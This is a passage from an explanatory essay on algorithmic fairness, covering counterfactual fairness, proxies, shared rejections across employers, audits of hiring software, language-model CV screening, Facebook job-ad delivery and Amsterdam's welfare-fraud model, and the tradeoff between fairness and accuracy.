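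In their main example, an insurer wants to predict accidents but cannot observe how aggressively people drive. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Let G be 1 for members of that race and 0 for everyone else, U a driver's aggressiveness, X the redness of the car on some scale, and Y the cost of the driver's accidents in hundreds of dollars. Kusner and colleagues use linear equations, which with convenient numbers could be

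X = 2G + U and Y = 3U.

Suppose half of all drivers belong to that race, and aggressiveness has a mean and standard deviation of 1. If the insurer deletes race from its data, its best linear prediction is Ŷ = 1.5X. If it keeps race, the best prediction is Ŷ = 3X − 6G. Now take two drivers of average aggressiveness, one from each group.

| | Member of the race | Other driver |
|---|---|---|
| Redness of car, X | 3 | 1 |
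| True cost | $300 | $300 |
| Premium from the car alone | $450 | $150 |
| Premium from the car and race | $300 | $300 |

Changing the first driver's race in the model, while keeping aggressiveness the same, lowers the redness from 3 to 1. The premium based on the car alone falls from $450 to $150, so it is not counterfactually fair. The premium based on both the car and race stays at $300, because the insurer has subtracted the part of the redness that comes from race. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) gets the same result in a version with gender and engine power.

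Including race is not enough if discrimination affects the outcome itself, as at the university where racism lowers minority students' grades. The most accurate prediction will then still depend on race. Kusner and colleagues propose using only the factors that race does not affect. They tried this with data on 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades. One of their models predicted each student's entrance-exam score and college grades from race and sex, then used only how far the student's actual results were above or below those predictions. Its typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.894 for a model that left out race and sex and 0.873 for one that used everything.

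Accuracy fell modestly, but the experiment cannot show that the predictions were fair, because the fairness check assumed that the causal model was right. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, even experimental data. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) reports that insurers and insurance researchers have made little use of counterfactual fairness, partly because it is hard to specify a causal model and to turn counterfactuals into rules that a regulator can enforce.

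*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) mentions the hope that causal criteria will escape some of the impossibility theorems. Kusner and colleagues claim that the conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates becomes irrelevant because they aim to predict a version of the outcome that group membership does not affect, and that version has equal base rates across groups. This avoids the conflict by changing which outcome is predicted, and a bank that needs to predict actual defaults still has unequal base rates.

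Counterfactual fairness can also be too strict. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) imagines a transport department that measures people's driving ability, predicts their accident rates and issues licences accordingly. If a protected trait affects driving ability, as age might, the predictions are counterfactually unfair, although it seems fair to refuse a licence to someone who drives badly.

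Kusner and colleagues have a looser version that permits some causal paths. They apply it to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments; it arose overall because women more often applied to competitive ones. Kusner and colleagues accept the overall gap if women chose those departments freely. A critic who thinks schools had steered women away from the less competitive subjects would reject it, and nobody can tell from the equations which view is right.

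### What changing someone's race would mean

American courts also use a counterfactual test. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* quotes the Supreme Court's 2020 instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, deny that sex or race is a single thing that an analyst can change while keeping everything else the same.

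A causal model represents sex as a personal trait that causes other things, such as choosing to study mathematics. The method assumes that one can change any of these causal links without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of the supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social category. They compare this to Catholicism, where attending Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of the religion rather than effects of it. One Catholic can stop attending Mass without changing the religion, but if all Catholics went to a Saturday synagogue service instead, Catholicism itself would have changed.

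They defend this view by asking why sex discrimination is wrong. A university that rejects applicants with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but rejecting women is a different kind of wrong, because earlobes make no difference to the rest of people's lives. If society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would be more serious. A model that removes such patterns to isolate the effect of sex therefore removes the reason for caring about that effect.

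Individual fairness means treating similar people similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this idea to a bank that rejects a Black applicant and accepts a white applicant with a higher income. If income is separate from race, the applicants are not alike, and the bank may have treated them fairly. But if having a lower income is part of what it is to be Black in the United States, the applicants may be alike despite the difference in income.

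Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause. They treat "changing a person's race" as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all together. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that many experiments change only a signal of race, not race itself. For example, a researcher can send employers identical applications under different names and compare the replies. Weinberger accepts that deciding what counts as a signal of race involves sociology and morality, and considers the method compatible with the view that race is socially constructed.

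*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* replies that the real objection was never that race is hard to change in practice. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* accepts that researchers can test for discrimination, but argues that every test relies on a theory of what race is and a theory of how people should be treated in light of it. Researchers have rarely stated either theory.

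Those assumptions are easy to defend for a name on a job application, because a name has nothing to do with doing the job, but they are harder to defend for an algorithm that never sees names. An auditor can change any input to an algorithm and run it again, which isn't possible with an employer. But an auditor who changes an applicant's ZIP code and leaves the income alone has assumed that ZIP code is a signal of race and income is not. Another auditor might change both and reach the opposite conclusion.

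### Why deleting the protected trait is not enough

The same disagreement affects the obvious remedy of deleting race or sex from the data. Other features often carry the same information. Dwork and colleagues cite a study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male friends on Facebook to predict whether he was interested in men, so deleting his own answer would not have hidden his preference. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, a hiring model that favours mathematics graduates is still using sex, even if sex is not in its data, because society treats mathematics as a male subject.

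Deleting the trait can also cause mistakes, as it did for the car insurer. Dwork and colleagues imagine two cultures. One steers its most talented students towards engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, and the other does the reverse. An employer who looks for finance students without knowing their culture will find the most talented students from one culture and the less talented ones from the other.

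A stricter rule would require deleting proxies too, but people disagree about what makes a feature a proxy. The Encyclopedia describes four accounts, and whether two of its examples count as proxies depends on which account one accepts.

| A feature is a proxy if... | A women's college, used in hiring programmers | ZIP code, used in lending |
|---|---|---|
| it correlates strongly with the trait | Unclear: its graduates are nearly all women, but most women went elsewhere | Yes, where housing is segregated |
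| it predicts the outcome only because of that correlation | Yes, if the college's teaching makes no difference | No, because it also reflects income and wealth |
| past injustice explains the link | Depends on the history | Yes, given past housing discrimination |
| someone uses it to select by the trait | Depends on the employer | Depends on the lender |

The US Supreme Court relied partly on intention in 1979, when it upheld a preference for veterans in Massachusetts civil service jobs. Almost all veterans were men, but the court saw no evidence that the legislature had adopted the preference to exclude women. An account based on intention works badly for machine learning, because a model can end up using a substitute for sex without anyone intending it. Past injustice better explains why people object to the use of ZIP codes. But past discrimination also accounts for some of the racial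 gap in income, and a lender that could not consider income would struggle to tell who can afford a loan.

### Complaints that need no comparison

Some complaints would remain even if an algorithm treated everyone alike. The simplest is that it misjudged someone. In one of the Encyclopedia's examples, a bank's records happen to include several borrowers called Jamila who defaulted. The model learns that the name predicts default, and the bank rejects a new Jamila who would have repaid. In the bank's defence, every method makes mistakes, and a mistake by the best method available may just be bad luck. Jamila's complaint is stronger if the bank could easily have noticed that first names were affecting its lending decisions.

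A person may also object to being judged by what other people did, even if the prediction is right. Some critics want decision-makers to avoid such generalizations, at least about certain groups, while others want them to use statistics about narrower groups. Benjamin Eidelson allows statistics about race or sex if the decision-maker also considers how the person's own choices set them apart. For example, a judge might give weight to a young defendant's perfect record of attending court. Frederick Schauer, by contrast, argues that equality sometimes requires ignoring real differences between people and treating everyone the same.

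Humans also generalize from past cases. An interviewer who trusts a good reference relies on how earlier candidates with good references turned out. Gabbrielle Johnson argues that because people and learning algorithms both reason this way, neither can avoid bias. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to generalization itself, but it does not answer Eidelson, who objects only to ignoring a person's own choices. An algorithm can take those choices into account only if someone recorded them.

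Human review does not necessarily correct a score's unfairness. Alex Albright studied judges in Kentucky who could override bail recommendations that were based on risk scores. When the system had not recommended cash bail, the judges imposed it more often on Black defendants than on white defendants. The study does not show how the same judges would have decided without scores.

People who are turned down for a job or a loan often want to know why. An explanation can help them find mistakes, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. In *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Ahn (2026) points out that a hiring system can recommend the same share of every group and still leave applicants no way to correct its results. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people also need to know how decisions are made so that they can plan for them. Other philosophers think that respect for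 a person requires an explanation even if it changes nothing.

These aims can call for different explanations. A short credit history might have counted most against a borrower, but she cannot change that, so the most useful explanation might be that paying off one card would have got her the loan.

Michael Selmi replies that the human mind can be the ultimate "black box". A manager who rejects someone may not know the real reason, and philosophers disagree about whether to demand more of algorithms than of people. But an applicant for a benefit can usually challenge an official's decision without knowing what went on in the official's mind, by arguing that the official misapplied the agency's published rules. It is much harder to challenge the output of a model that combines hundreds of features, unless its developers provide something the applicant can dispute.

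Linda Eggert's reasons for wanting a human decision-maker would apply even if an algorithm could explain its decisions. She argues that moral duties do not constrain machines, and that machines lack "moral receptiveness", the ability to appreciate the moral side of what they do. A judge can see that jailing a defendant would leave a child without a caregiver, even if no developer thought to include that in the data.

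Even if moral duties bind the people who choose the target and the threshold, those people never consider the individual case, which is what concerns Eggert. Having an official approve each recommendation is not enough either, if the official does so without thinking about the person. A harder problem for her view is that a human decision-maker may make more mistakes than an algorithm. Orly Lobel and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can make decisions fairer by reducing bias, and a defendant might reasonably prefer a more accurate machine to a morally sensitive judge.

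### When every institution makes the same mistake

Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary rejection does not necessarily wrong anyone. Human decision-makers have always used some arbitrary criteria, but these varied, so a person rejected by one bank for a silly reason could go to another. A single algorithm can replace thousands of decision-makers. If every bank uses the same model and it rejects Jamila because of her name, she cannot borrow from any of them. The same can happen if the banks use different models trained on the same data. Creel and Hellman hold that arbitrariness then becomes a moral concern, because it shuts her out of an important opportunity.

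Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, as in the worked example. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject a particular person is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so probably everyone gets at least one offer. If all five use the same model, they all reject the same 200 people, who get no offers. The total is 1,000 wrongful rejections in both cases, and you couldn't tell the cases apart by checking each employer's confusion matrix separately.

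The comparison is too favorable to human decision-makers, whose mistakes are not independent either. When employers shared a prejudice against Black applicants, they all rejected the same people without using any software.

It is also unclear how much of the wrong comes from arbitrariness. Someone whose low score is accurate may also lose every chance of a loan. Creel and Hellman can say that the banks have a reason to reject that person but no reason to reject Jamila. But if being shut out of borrowing altogether is what matters, the accurately scored person also has some complaint, and fixing the model's mistakes would not remove it.

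Employers could reduce shared rejections by using different models, since models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals. In the example, this would spread the same number of mistakes over more people, so almost everyone would get at least one offer. It would help less where jobs are scarce, because some qualified people would go without a job anyway. Buying models from different suppliers might not help if they were trained on the same records.

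## Measuring bias in deployed systems and language models

Few outsiders have had the records to check whether deployed hiring software makes the same mistakes everywhere. Researchers can look for bias in a working system by comparing its recorded decisions, sending it applications that differ in one detail, buying advertisements to see who receives them, or inspecting the model itself, but each method relies on an assumption that can fail.

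### Comparing recorded decisions

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for shared rejections in 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One company, pymetrics, screened all of the applications between December 2018 and December 2022. Kathleen Creel, one of the two philosophers who had warned about shared rejections, worked on the study.

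Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. It recommends applicants who score above 0.5. About 42% of applications are not recommended, and a recruiter is unlikely to look at them because a position attracts 2,404 applications on average.

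Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, above the 80% that American regulators use as a warning threshold. But an employer fills one position at a time, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each position with enough data. In 10.6% of positions, the rate for Black applicants was below 80% of the top group's rate and the gap was statistically significant. The figure for Asian applicants was 5.3%. At the top group's rate, the models would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people for these positions.

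Averages can hide such gaps because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a company's models select 60% of white applicants for both warehouse and finance jobs, but 90% of Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 30% for finance jobs. If each group applies in equal numbers to the two types of job, both groups have an overall selection rate of 60%. Bana gives a similar example in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026). The article says 26% of Black applicants applied to positions that put them at a disadvantage, but that figure is the share of applications, and the share of applicants was 31%.

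The records also contain evidence that the models tend to reject the same people. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with the roughly 3% expected if the models had rejected people independently at the average rate. This is partly because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who plays badly once carries those results into every application during that time.

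Bommasani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The rejections were about as scattered as they would have been if the companies had decided independently. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters had made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and a weak candidate would collect rejections even from employers who used separate methods. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of applicants' quality, but a simulation partly answers the objection. They ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant, so nobody was a poor match for every job. Even so, applicants who chose among plausible positions would need to apply to 25 of them to bring the risk of being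 rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Error rates are harder to compare than selection rates, because employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* describes one remedy, selecting some people regardless of their score. This is expensive for employers. In the worked example, the employer rejected 68 applicants from group B, four of whom were qualified, so it would have to hire 17 of the 68 at random to find one qualified person on average. A court using this method would have to release some defendants it considered dangerous.

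Recorded decisions can also mislead when cases differ in ways the researcher hasn't noticed. A study of parole hearings found that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero before each meal break, then recovered, which suggested that judges are harsher when hungry. Other researchers later found that prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed much less often, came last in each session.

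*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, followed candidates through seven stages of a partly automated hiring process. Men and women had statistically indistinguishable results overall, but the overall results hid substantial disparities. The agency lacked key information about how its supplier's software matched candidates to jobs.

### Applications that differ in one detail

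To rule out hidden differences between people, researchers can use matched testers or invented applicants. In the 1990s, Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 testers of similar age, education and dress to bargain for cars at about 150 dealerships, following a script. Dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with matched CVs under different names. CVs with names such as Emily and Greg got 50% more callbacks than those with names such as Lakisha and Jamal, an advantage equal to about eight extra years of experience.

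The method assumes that the name signals only race. Employers may also have inferred social class from it, or preferred familiar names. *Testing discrimination in practice* points out that this would not excuse them, but it would change what the 50% measures. The method probably also understates discrimination, because the researchers gave both applicants in a pair the same kind of neighbourhood, while employers may penalise real applicants for where they live.

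Tests that swap names can miss bias in software. The pymetrics models use data on how people play games, not their names, so they would pass any such test, yet they recommend Black applicants at much lower rates for some jobs. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an internal Amazon tool that learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Changing the name on such a CV from Emily to Greg would not have removed that word.

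Researchers can also use matched applications to check whether a repair has worked. A common repair is to remove some past cases from the training data until both groups have the same success rate. *The Illusion of Fairness*, by Sariola, Button and colleagues, tested this repair in 2026 with data from an experiment on age, in which researchers had sent 40,208 fictitious CVs to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of comparable applicants aged about 50 or 65.

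Sariola and colleagues deleted some older applicants who had got no callback, so that the two age groups had equal callback rates, and then trained models to imitate the employers. They compared the two groups' false positive rates. Measured against the employers' actual decisions, one type of model, a random forest, seemed to favour older applicants by about 3 percentage points.

But the employers had discriminated, so their decisions were a poor standard. Because the CVs were comparable, fair employers would have called back both groups equally often. The researchers changed the recorded decisions in the test data, starting with those where age seemed to have mattered most, until the callback rates matched. Against these adjusted decisions, the random forest favoured younger applicants by 4 points and a neural network favoured them by 9.5 points, which is the source of the paper's headline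 gap of about 10%.

Their arithmetic example shows how correcting the records can reveal a larger gap in false positive rates. Employers ignored 100 younger and 100 older applicants, and a model selects 30 of the younger and 20 of the older ones, so the false positive rates are 30% and 20%. Suppose that 20 other younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and the model selected 15 of them. Suppose also that 20 of the ignored older applicants missed callbacks because of their age, and the model selected 15 of them. After correction, the rates are 45/120, or 37.5%, for younger applicants and 5/80, or about 6%, for older ones. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to about 31, although the model's selections haven't changed.

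The 10% figure should not be taken as typical. Nobody knows which applicants lost a callback because of their age, so the corrected records are estimates. The models also predicted callbacks poorly, scoring 0.58 to 0.59 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The change of direction is still a good reason not to test a model against the same kind of biased decisions it learned from. Correcting the training data as well reduced the random forest's gap to 1.7 points.

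### Language models as recruiters

Researchers can have a language model assess the same CV thousands of times under different names, which makes matched testing easy. Such tests have produced opposite results.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that convert text into numbers and rank CVs by how closely they match a job description. They used more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of the tests and female-associated names in only 11%. These are shares of statistical tests, so they don't measure the size of each preference.

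Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked chatbots such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide which applicants to interview. Given a simple prompt with an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed little bias. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, the models consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%.

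The two experiments tested different kinds of model. Wilson and Caliskan's models measured how similar two texts were, and may have picked up associations between names and occupations from their training text. Chatbots also go through later training that shapes how they answer questions, including questions about race and sex, and this might produce the opposite bias. Neither experiment establishes the cause, but they show that "language models are biased against Black applicants" and "language models are biased in favour of Black applicants" are both too general, because the direction of the bias depends on the kind of model and the prompt.

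The result also depends on how the text signals the applicant's group. Karvonen and Marks found that removing names was not enough to prevent bias, because models could infer race from details such as the applicant's college. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) varied the dialect instead of the name, giving models texts in African American English and standard American English that did not mention race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes. An employer who tested only names might therefore conclude that a chatbot slightly favours Black applicants and miss that it penalizes those who write in this dialect.

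Even simple language software can treat dialects differently. *Testing discrimination in practice* cites a 2016 study in which a popular language-identification tool classified 13.2% of tweets in African American English as not English, compared with 7.6% of tweets in the English more typical of white users. A company that used the tool to filter out foreign-language posts would wrongly discard a larger share of posts in African American English before any other model processed them.

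A model can also look fair because it is bad at the job. A program that gives every applicant 50 out of 100 passes any test that changes only the applicant's name, but it is useless for hiring. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI tools for screening CVs, calls a subtler version of this problem an "Illusion of Neutrality". It argues that auditors often assume a tool is competent without checking. Auditors can check by including pairs in which one applicant is clearly better qualified. If the model barely distinguishes between them, its equal treatment of identical CVs from Emily and Lakisha is no evidence of fairness.

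Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments, and the newer ones may not be biased in the same direction. An employer would have to test the version it uses, with its own prompt and with CVs like those it receives.

### Buying job advertisements

Some people miss out on a job because they never see it advertised. Outsiders can test a platform for this by buying advertisements on it. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) traces the issue to 2016, when ProPublica revealed that Facebook let advertisers use traits such as race and gender to exclude people from seeing job and housing advertisements. Facebook took two and a half years to remove the feature. Attention then turned to Facebook's algorithm, which chooses who sees an advertisement even when the advertiser excludes nobody.

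The campaign group Global Witness tested that algorithm by buying advertisements that linked to real job openings. It targeted adults of any gender and asked Facebook to maximise clicks. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that in France women made up 93% of the people who saw the advertisement for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw the one for mechanics. In the Netherlands, according to the British website Ekklesia, 97% of the people who saw an advertisement for a receptionist were women and 79% of those who saw one for a chef were men. Across six countries, men made up 90.9% of the people who saw the advertisements for mechanics.

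Complaints followed in both countries. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that the way Facebook delivered job advertisements was discriminatory. In a decision dated 10 October 2025, France's equalities regulator, the Défenseur des Droits, found that the system treats users differently because of their gender and called this indirect discrimination. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported that Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French ruling.

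In its defence, Meta says that its algorithm shows advertisements to the people most likely to be interested. It told the French regulator that a sports brand likewise advertises in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one. This defence has some merit. If few women click on job advertisements for mechanics, an employer who pays for clicks gets more for its money by reaching men. The test also cannot show whether the algorithm used gender or only past behaviour.

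But a modest difference in interest can produce an extreme difference in who sees a job advertisement. Suppose an audience is half men and half women, and 2% of the men and 1% of the women would click on the advertisement. An algorithm that maximizes clicks and has no other information about people will show it only to men, even though a third of the interested people are women. The magazine comparison is also imperfect because anyone can buy a sports magazine, while a woman who wants to be a mechanic can't choose to see an advertisement she doesn't know exists.

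The method has two weaknesses. Testers depend on the platform's own count of who saw an advertisement, and men and women may differ in when they are online or in how much other advertisers pay to reach them. Testers can reduce the second problem by advertising two jobs with the same requirements at the same time, one done mostly by men and the other mostly by women. Qualifications and time of day then cannot explain a difference between the two audiences.

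### Inspecting the model: Amsterdam's welfare experiment

Researchers can sometimes obtain the model itself. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* describes a two-year effort to obtain the training data, model file and code for welfare-fraud software in Rotterdam. The journalists' later summary, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, says the algorithm ranked people partly by their clothing and fluency in Dutch. But a model file does not reveal who will apply or what officials will do with a score.

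Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to investigate fewer welfare applicants while finding a higher share of applications with serious errors. The model scored each application on 15 features, such as a person's assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so any prejudice among the investigators could pass into the model.

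Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the first version of the algorithm, in which a positive is a recommendation to investigate.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
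| Positive predictive value | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last suggests bias against Dutch applicants, since those who were flagged were more likely to be innocent. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought predictive values measured efficiency more than the effect on vulnerable groups.

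Unlike the false positive rate, the city's measure divides the number of wrongly flagged applicants by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating. The figures in the table imply that 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants had applications that needed investigating. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the groups would be equal on the city's measure. But an applicant whose application didn't need investigating would have a 28% chance of being flagged if Dutch and a 37% chance if not, because such applicants make up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group.

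When the city tested the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city also checked its caseworkers, who showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging more women and more Dutch nationals.

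To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among applications that had needed investigating, it gave those from non-Western applicants less weight and those from Western applicants more. Among the rest, it did the opposite. The new model learned a weaker link between features common among non-Western applicants and a need for investigation, and most of the gap disappeared. But the gap in predictive values grew. The difference in false positive rates between parents and people without children, which the city had not checked, also grew.

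Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such a tradeoff "mathematically guaranteed". The theorems show that certain gaps cannot all be zero when base rates differ, not that narrowing one must always widen another.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The bias had reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also recommended more investigations than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that needed one.

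The training data fairly clearly caused some of the extra investigations. More than half of the cases in it had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. A model trained on such data will overestimate risk, and the city could have raised the threshold to compensate. The reversal is harder to explain, and chance may have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the women's rate would have been 22% higher. A gap at least that large would arise about 15% of the time even if the model treated both groups alike. Privacy law prevented the journalists from examining individual cases, so they sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned totals. The city couldn't reproduce some of its own earlier results.

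Other evidence suggests that a correction needs checking after it goes into use. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a different correction, separate thresholds for each group, to models from several fields. This reduced the gap in selection rates in 9 of 14 cases where the gap had been large, but increased it in 3 of 4 cases where the groups had been nearly equal. Small samples and the way the thresholds were fitted accounted for the five cases where a large gap did not shrink.

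In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, stopped the pilot. He said later that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm that showed "enormous bias". The project manager had wanted another 12 months to improve it. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Some critics had objected to more than the error rates. In March 2022, a council representing welfare recipients told the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that correcting for nationality could leave migrant women worse off than either migrants or women in general. He also doubted that a government should judge people by such predictions at all, an objection that reweighting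 could not have resolved.

After ending the pilot, the city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

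## Fairness against accuracy and other aims

Amsterdam's pilot fell short on both fairness and accuracy. Other institutions have to decide how much accuracy they would give up for fairness, and researchers disagree about whether they need to give up any.

### Why a constraint should cost something

The theoretical case for a tradeoff is short. Suppose an employer looks for the rule that selects the most qualified people, then looks again among only those rules that give equal selection rates. Every rule in the second search was also available in the first, so the second search cannot find a better one. If U(d) measures how well a rule d serves the employer's aim, and F is the set of rules that satisfy the fairness measure, then

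max U(d) over rules in F ≤ max U(d) over all rules.

The loss can be large, as in the hiring example with calibrated scores. An employer with 82 places does best by hiring everyone who scores at least 0.5, which means 50 people from group A and 32 from group B. To narrow the gap in selection rates, it has to replace people from group A who have an 80% chance of being qualified with people from group B who have a 6% chance.

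| Selected from A | Selected from B | Gap in selection rates | Qualified people selected, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 | 18 points | 56.0 |
| 47 | 35 | 12 points | 53.8 |
| 44 | 38 | 6 points | 51.6 |
| 41 | 41 | 0 points | 49.3 |

With equal selection rates, this employer selects about seven fewer qualified people. The four rows lie on a Pareto frontier, the set of options that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. An employer who picked 50 people from group A and 32 from group B at random would be well below the frontier, with the same 18-point gap but only about 31 qualified people. That employer could move to the last row and both narrow the gap and select more qualified people.

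In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove that for a wide range of group measures, the decision rules on the frontier between fairness and performance are score thresholds that may differ between groups. The frontier's position depends on the population, the decision-maker's aims and the chosen measure, but not on how developers build the algorithm. For some measures, the best rule sets an upper limit on the score. For example, an employer who must equalize positive predictive values might have to turn away some of the strongest applicants in one group.

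The inequality always holds, but it implies a real loss only under three assumptions. The first is that the records are right. If supervisors underrated good workers from group B, the count of 56 qualified people is wrong. The second is that the model is already the best available, unlike drawing names from a hat. The third is that accuracy measures what matters. When researchers trained a hospital model to predict illness instead of cost, it became worse at predicting costs, but a hospital that wanted to find sick patients lost nothing.

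### Public safety in Broward County

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated how much less violent crime is prevented when detention decisions must meet fairness requirements. Using ProPublica's COMPAS records on 3,377 Black and white defendants, they trained their own model, without race, to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. They then compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. The rule that prevented the most violent crime applied the same risk threshold to everybody. Meeting the fairness requirements meant setting different thresholds for Black and white defendants, so the court would detain some lower-risk people and release the same number of higher-risk people.

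| Requirement | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold also had a drawback, because it detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

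How harmful a fairness constraint looks depends partly on the measure used. Suppose that under the single threshold, 200 of the released defendants would commit a violent crime. A 9% rise means 18 more. Since the court still detains about 1,000 people, the positive predictive value, which is the share of detainees who would have committed a violent crime, falls by less than two percentage points. A study that reported only this value would make the change look small.

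Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, object that such estimates count arrests instead of crimes. They also report that models like COMPAS amplify the racial bias in the records. If the records are biased, a fairness constraint can reduce measured accuracy without reducing real accuracy.

For example, suppose 40 people in each of two neighbourhoods will commit an offence, and the police will arrest all 40 in the first but only 20 in the second. A court has 60 places in a supervision programme and fills them with the 60 people whom the police would arrest. If the court must instead choose 30 people from each neighbourhood, it will appear from arrest records to supervise only 50 offenders. But if the ten extra people from the second neighbourhood would have offended without being caught, the true number is still 60.

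If those ten people would not have offended, however, the true number is 50 and the trade-off is real. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. This is a good reason to doubt the 9% figure, but it also makes it hard to show that there is no trade-off. The objection is probably weaker for violent crime, the outcome Corbett-Davies and colleagues used, than for drug offences, because arrests for violence depend less on where the police patrol.

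### When the cost is small

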